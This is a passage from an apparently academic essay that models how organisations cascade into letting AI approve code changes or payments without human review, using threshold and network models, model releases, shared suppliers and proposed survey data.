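Open-source projects, whose code anyone can inspect, show something similar. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that contributors closed most joint human-AI pull requests without an explicit review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which many AI-generated changes received no review. It also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code. Careful review may therefore have become more work, which would give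 people a reason to stop.

This suggests how delegation could depend on others without imitation. At the company with the mandate, pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number while the number of reviewers grew only by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to read. As more developers used AI, keeping human review took more work for everyone, including those who had not adopted it. A team might abandon review once the queue passed a certain length. Its threshold would then depend on its colleagues' output, even if it had no interest in following their example.

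The same could happen with payments. If a company's suppliers used AI to split their monthly invoices into daily ones, its finance department would have about twenty times as many payments to approve and might let software approve the small ones. He and colleagues did not test whether the workload caused the fall in review, since the company they studied was introducing automated reviewers at the same time. A test would need teams whose workload rose for unrelated reasons.

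### Thresholds that move

Granovetter and Watts assume that thresholds stay fixed while a cascade runs. But AI models improve within months, and an improvement can lower many thresholds at once. In the earlier example, which used the formula from Andreoni and colleagues, a company that saved $100,000 a year by delegating had a threshold of 40 per cent. If a better model doubles the saving, the threshold falls to 30 per cent, even if no competitor changes what it does. If the better model also makes fewer errors, and this reduces the possible cost of being the odd one out from $500,000 to $400,000, the threshold falls to 25 per cent.

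A new model can then raise adoption both directly and through organisations responding to one another. In a large population with an average threshold of 25 per cent and a standard deviation of 11 points, about 1.7 per cent delegate. If a new model lowers every threshold by one point, about 0.4 per cent of the population will start delegating immediately. Others will follow them, and the total will settle at about 2.6 per cent. Roughly half of the increase comes directly from the release and half from organisations responding to one another. Someone who saw only the total could not separate the two effects, and a study that credited the whole increase to either one would be wrong.

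Whether thresholds stay fixed throughout a cascade depends on how quickly organisations respond. Engineers can try a new tool within days of seeing a colleague use it, so a cascade among them might finish between two AI model releases. A bank that reviews its payment controls once a year would see several new AI models released during one round of the threshold model. For such a bank, a single fixed curve F is probably a poor description, and it would be more useful to know how fast the curve is moving.

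*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, compares how many American businesses expected to use AI within six months with how many were using it six months later. Adoption was at first slower than expected, then briefly faster, and more recently close to expectations. According to TechInformed, over 20 per cent of businesses in late 2025 expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent were using it in the second quarter of 2026. The faster period could reflect better models, competitors' example or both. The recent accuracy of expectations suggests that no cascade has surprised firms lately, at least in ordinary use of AI.

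### A few common suppliers

Watts's cascade condition requires a sparse network in which almost nobody has two delegating neighbours early on. If many organisations buy software from the same supplier, one decision by that supplier can give thousands of them two or more delegating neighbours at once.

Suppose that 10,000 organisations each have a threshold of 0.18 and eight neighbours. Each organisation delegates only when at least two neighbours do, so a single pilot cannot spread. Suppose also that a supplier serving 5 per cent of organisations, scattered at random through the network, turns on automatic approval for all its customers. About 5.7 per cent of the other organisations will immediately have at least two delegating neighbours. In the earlier calculations, a random seed of about 1.2 per cent was enough for a global cascade even at a mean degree of 10. A supplier with a 5 per cent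 market share could therefore start a cascade in a population where an individual pilot would almost never do so.

Companies already change tools for large groups of employees at once. Shortly after the Microsoft study's observation period ended, the company announced that most of its engineers would lose their Claude Code licences in about a month and should move to Copilot CLI. Murphy-Hill and colleagues left out the following weeks because engineers who had been told to switch would have looked like willing adopters. A few months earlier, the company with the productivity mandate had withdrawn Cursor, another coding tool.

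Such decisions also violate the assumption that adoption is permanent. A supplier that finds a serious fault could turn off automatic approval for every customer on the same day. Organisations that had kept their human reviewers could cope, but others might have nobody left to approve payments.

The firms in the experiments responded to competitors in their own country but not to those in Germany, France or Italy, so the network of influence seems largely national. Suppliers often operate across borders, so delegation might spread between countries mainly through shared software, even if finance directors in one country ignore those in another.

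### Data for estimating thresholds and networks

To forecast with either model, researchers would need to estimate F(x) or the mean degree z. Some of the necessary information exists, but no source in this literature combines it for delegation.

| Information needed | What it would give | Closest existing source |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a person reviews each decision in a given class | The actual adoption share r | Companies' records of code review |
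| The share of peers that each organisation believes has delegated | The number it is responding to | European Central Bank and Bank of Italy surveys, for AI investment or adoption |
| What each organisation would do at several levels of peer adoption | F(x) directly | The lottery experiment by Lazzaro and colleagues, with individuals |
| The same organisation's answers over time | Whether thresholds are moving | The Census Bureau's survey, for AI use |
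| Which others each organisation watches | z | Microsoft's records of reviewers and managers, for employees |
| Each organisation's supplier and who controls its settings | How many could delegate in one step | No source discussed here |

The Census survey is the largest of these. Bonney and colleagues report that it draws on about 1.2 million businesses and asks each to respond every 12 weeks for a year. Repeated answers could narrow the uncertainty about thresholds that Berry and colleagues identified, because they show when a firm had not yet adopted AI as well as when it had. But each answer would have to include the firm's estimate of how many competitors used AI at the time. Only about 10 per cent of businesses responded during the supplementary survey on AI, and those that did may differ from the rest. Grundy and Breaux (2026), in *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI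 Users*, note that this supplement also asks why firms do not use AI, but a reason such as cost or lack of need doesn't reveal how many competitors would have to adopt it before the firm did.

The European Central Bank's survey could come closest to measuring F if it added a few questions. It could ask whether a firm would let AI approve small payments without review if 10, 25, 50 or 75 per cent of similar domestic firms did so. With 3,316 respondents, the standard error of an estimated standard deviation of 12.2 points would be about 0.15 points, compared with 0.43 in the earlier example of 400 organisations. The sample is therefore large enough for all but the closest cases. The greater problem is that finance directors may not accurately predict what they would do in a situation they have not faced. Researchers could check this by telling a random half of the firms the true share, as Baumann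 and colleagues did, and returning a year later to see which firms had stopped reviewing payments.

Estimating z would be harder. Cullen and colleagues cite a study of robot adoption in Turkey that used tax records to map which firms buy from one another. The map is extensive, but a company may watch a rival it never trades with and ignore most of its suppliers. A survey could ask finance directors which organisations' payment controls they know about. They would probably name only a few, and a follow-up with those organisations would show how many were watched by dozens of others.
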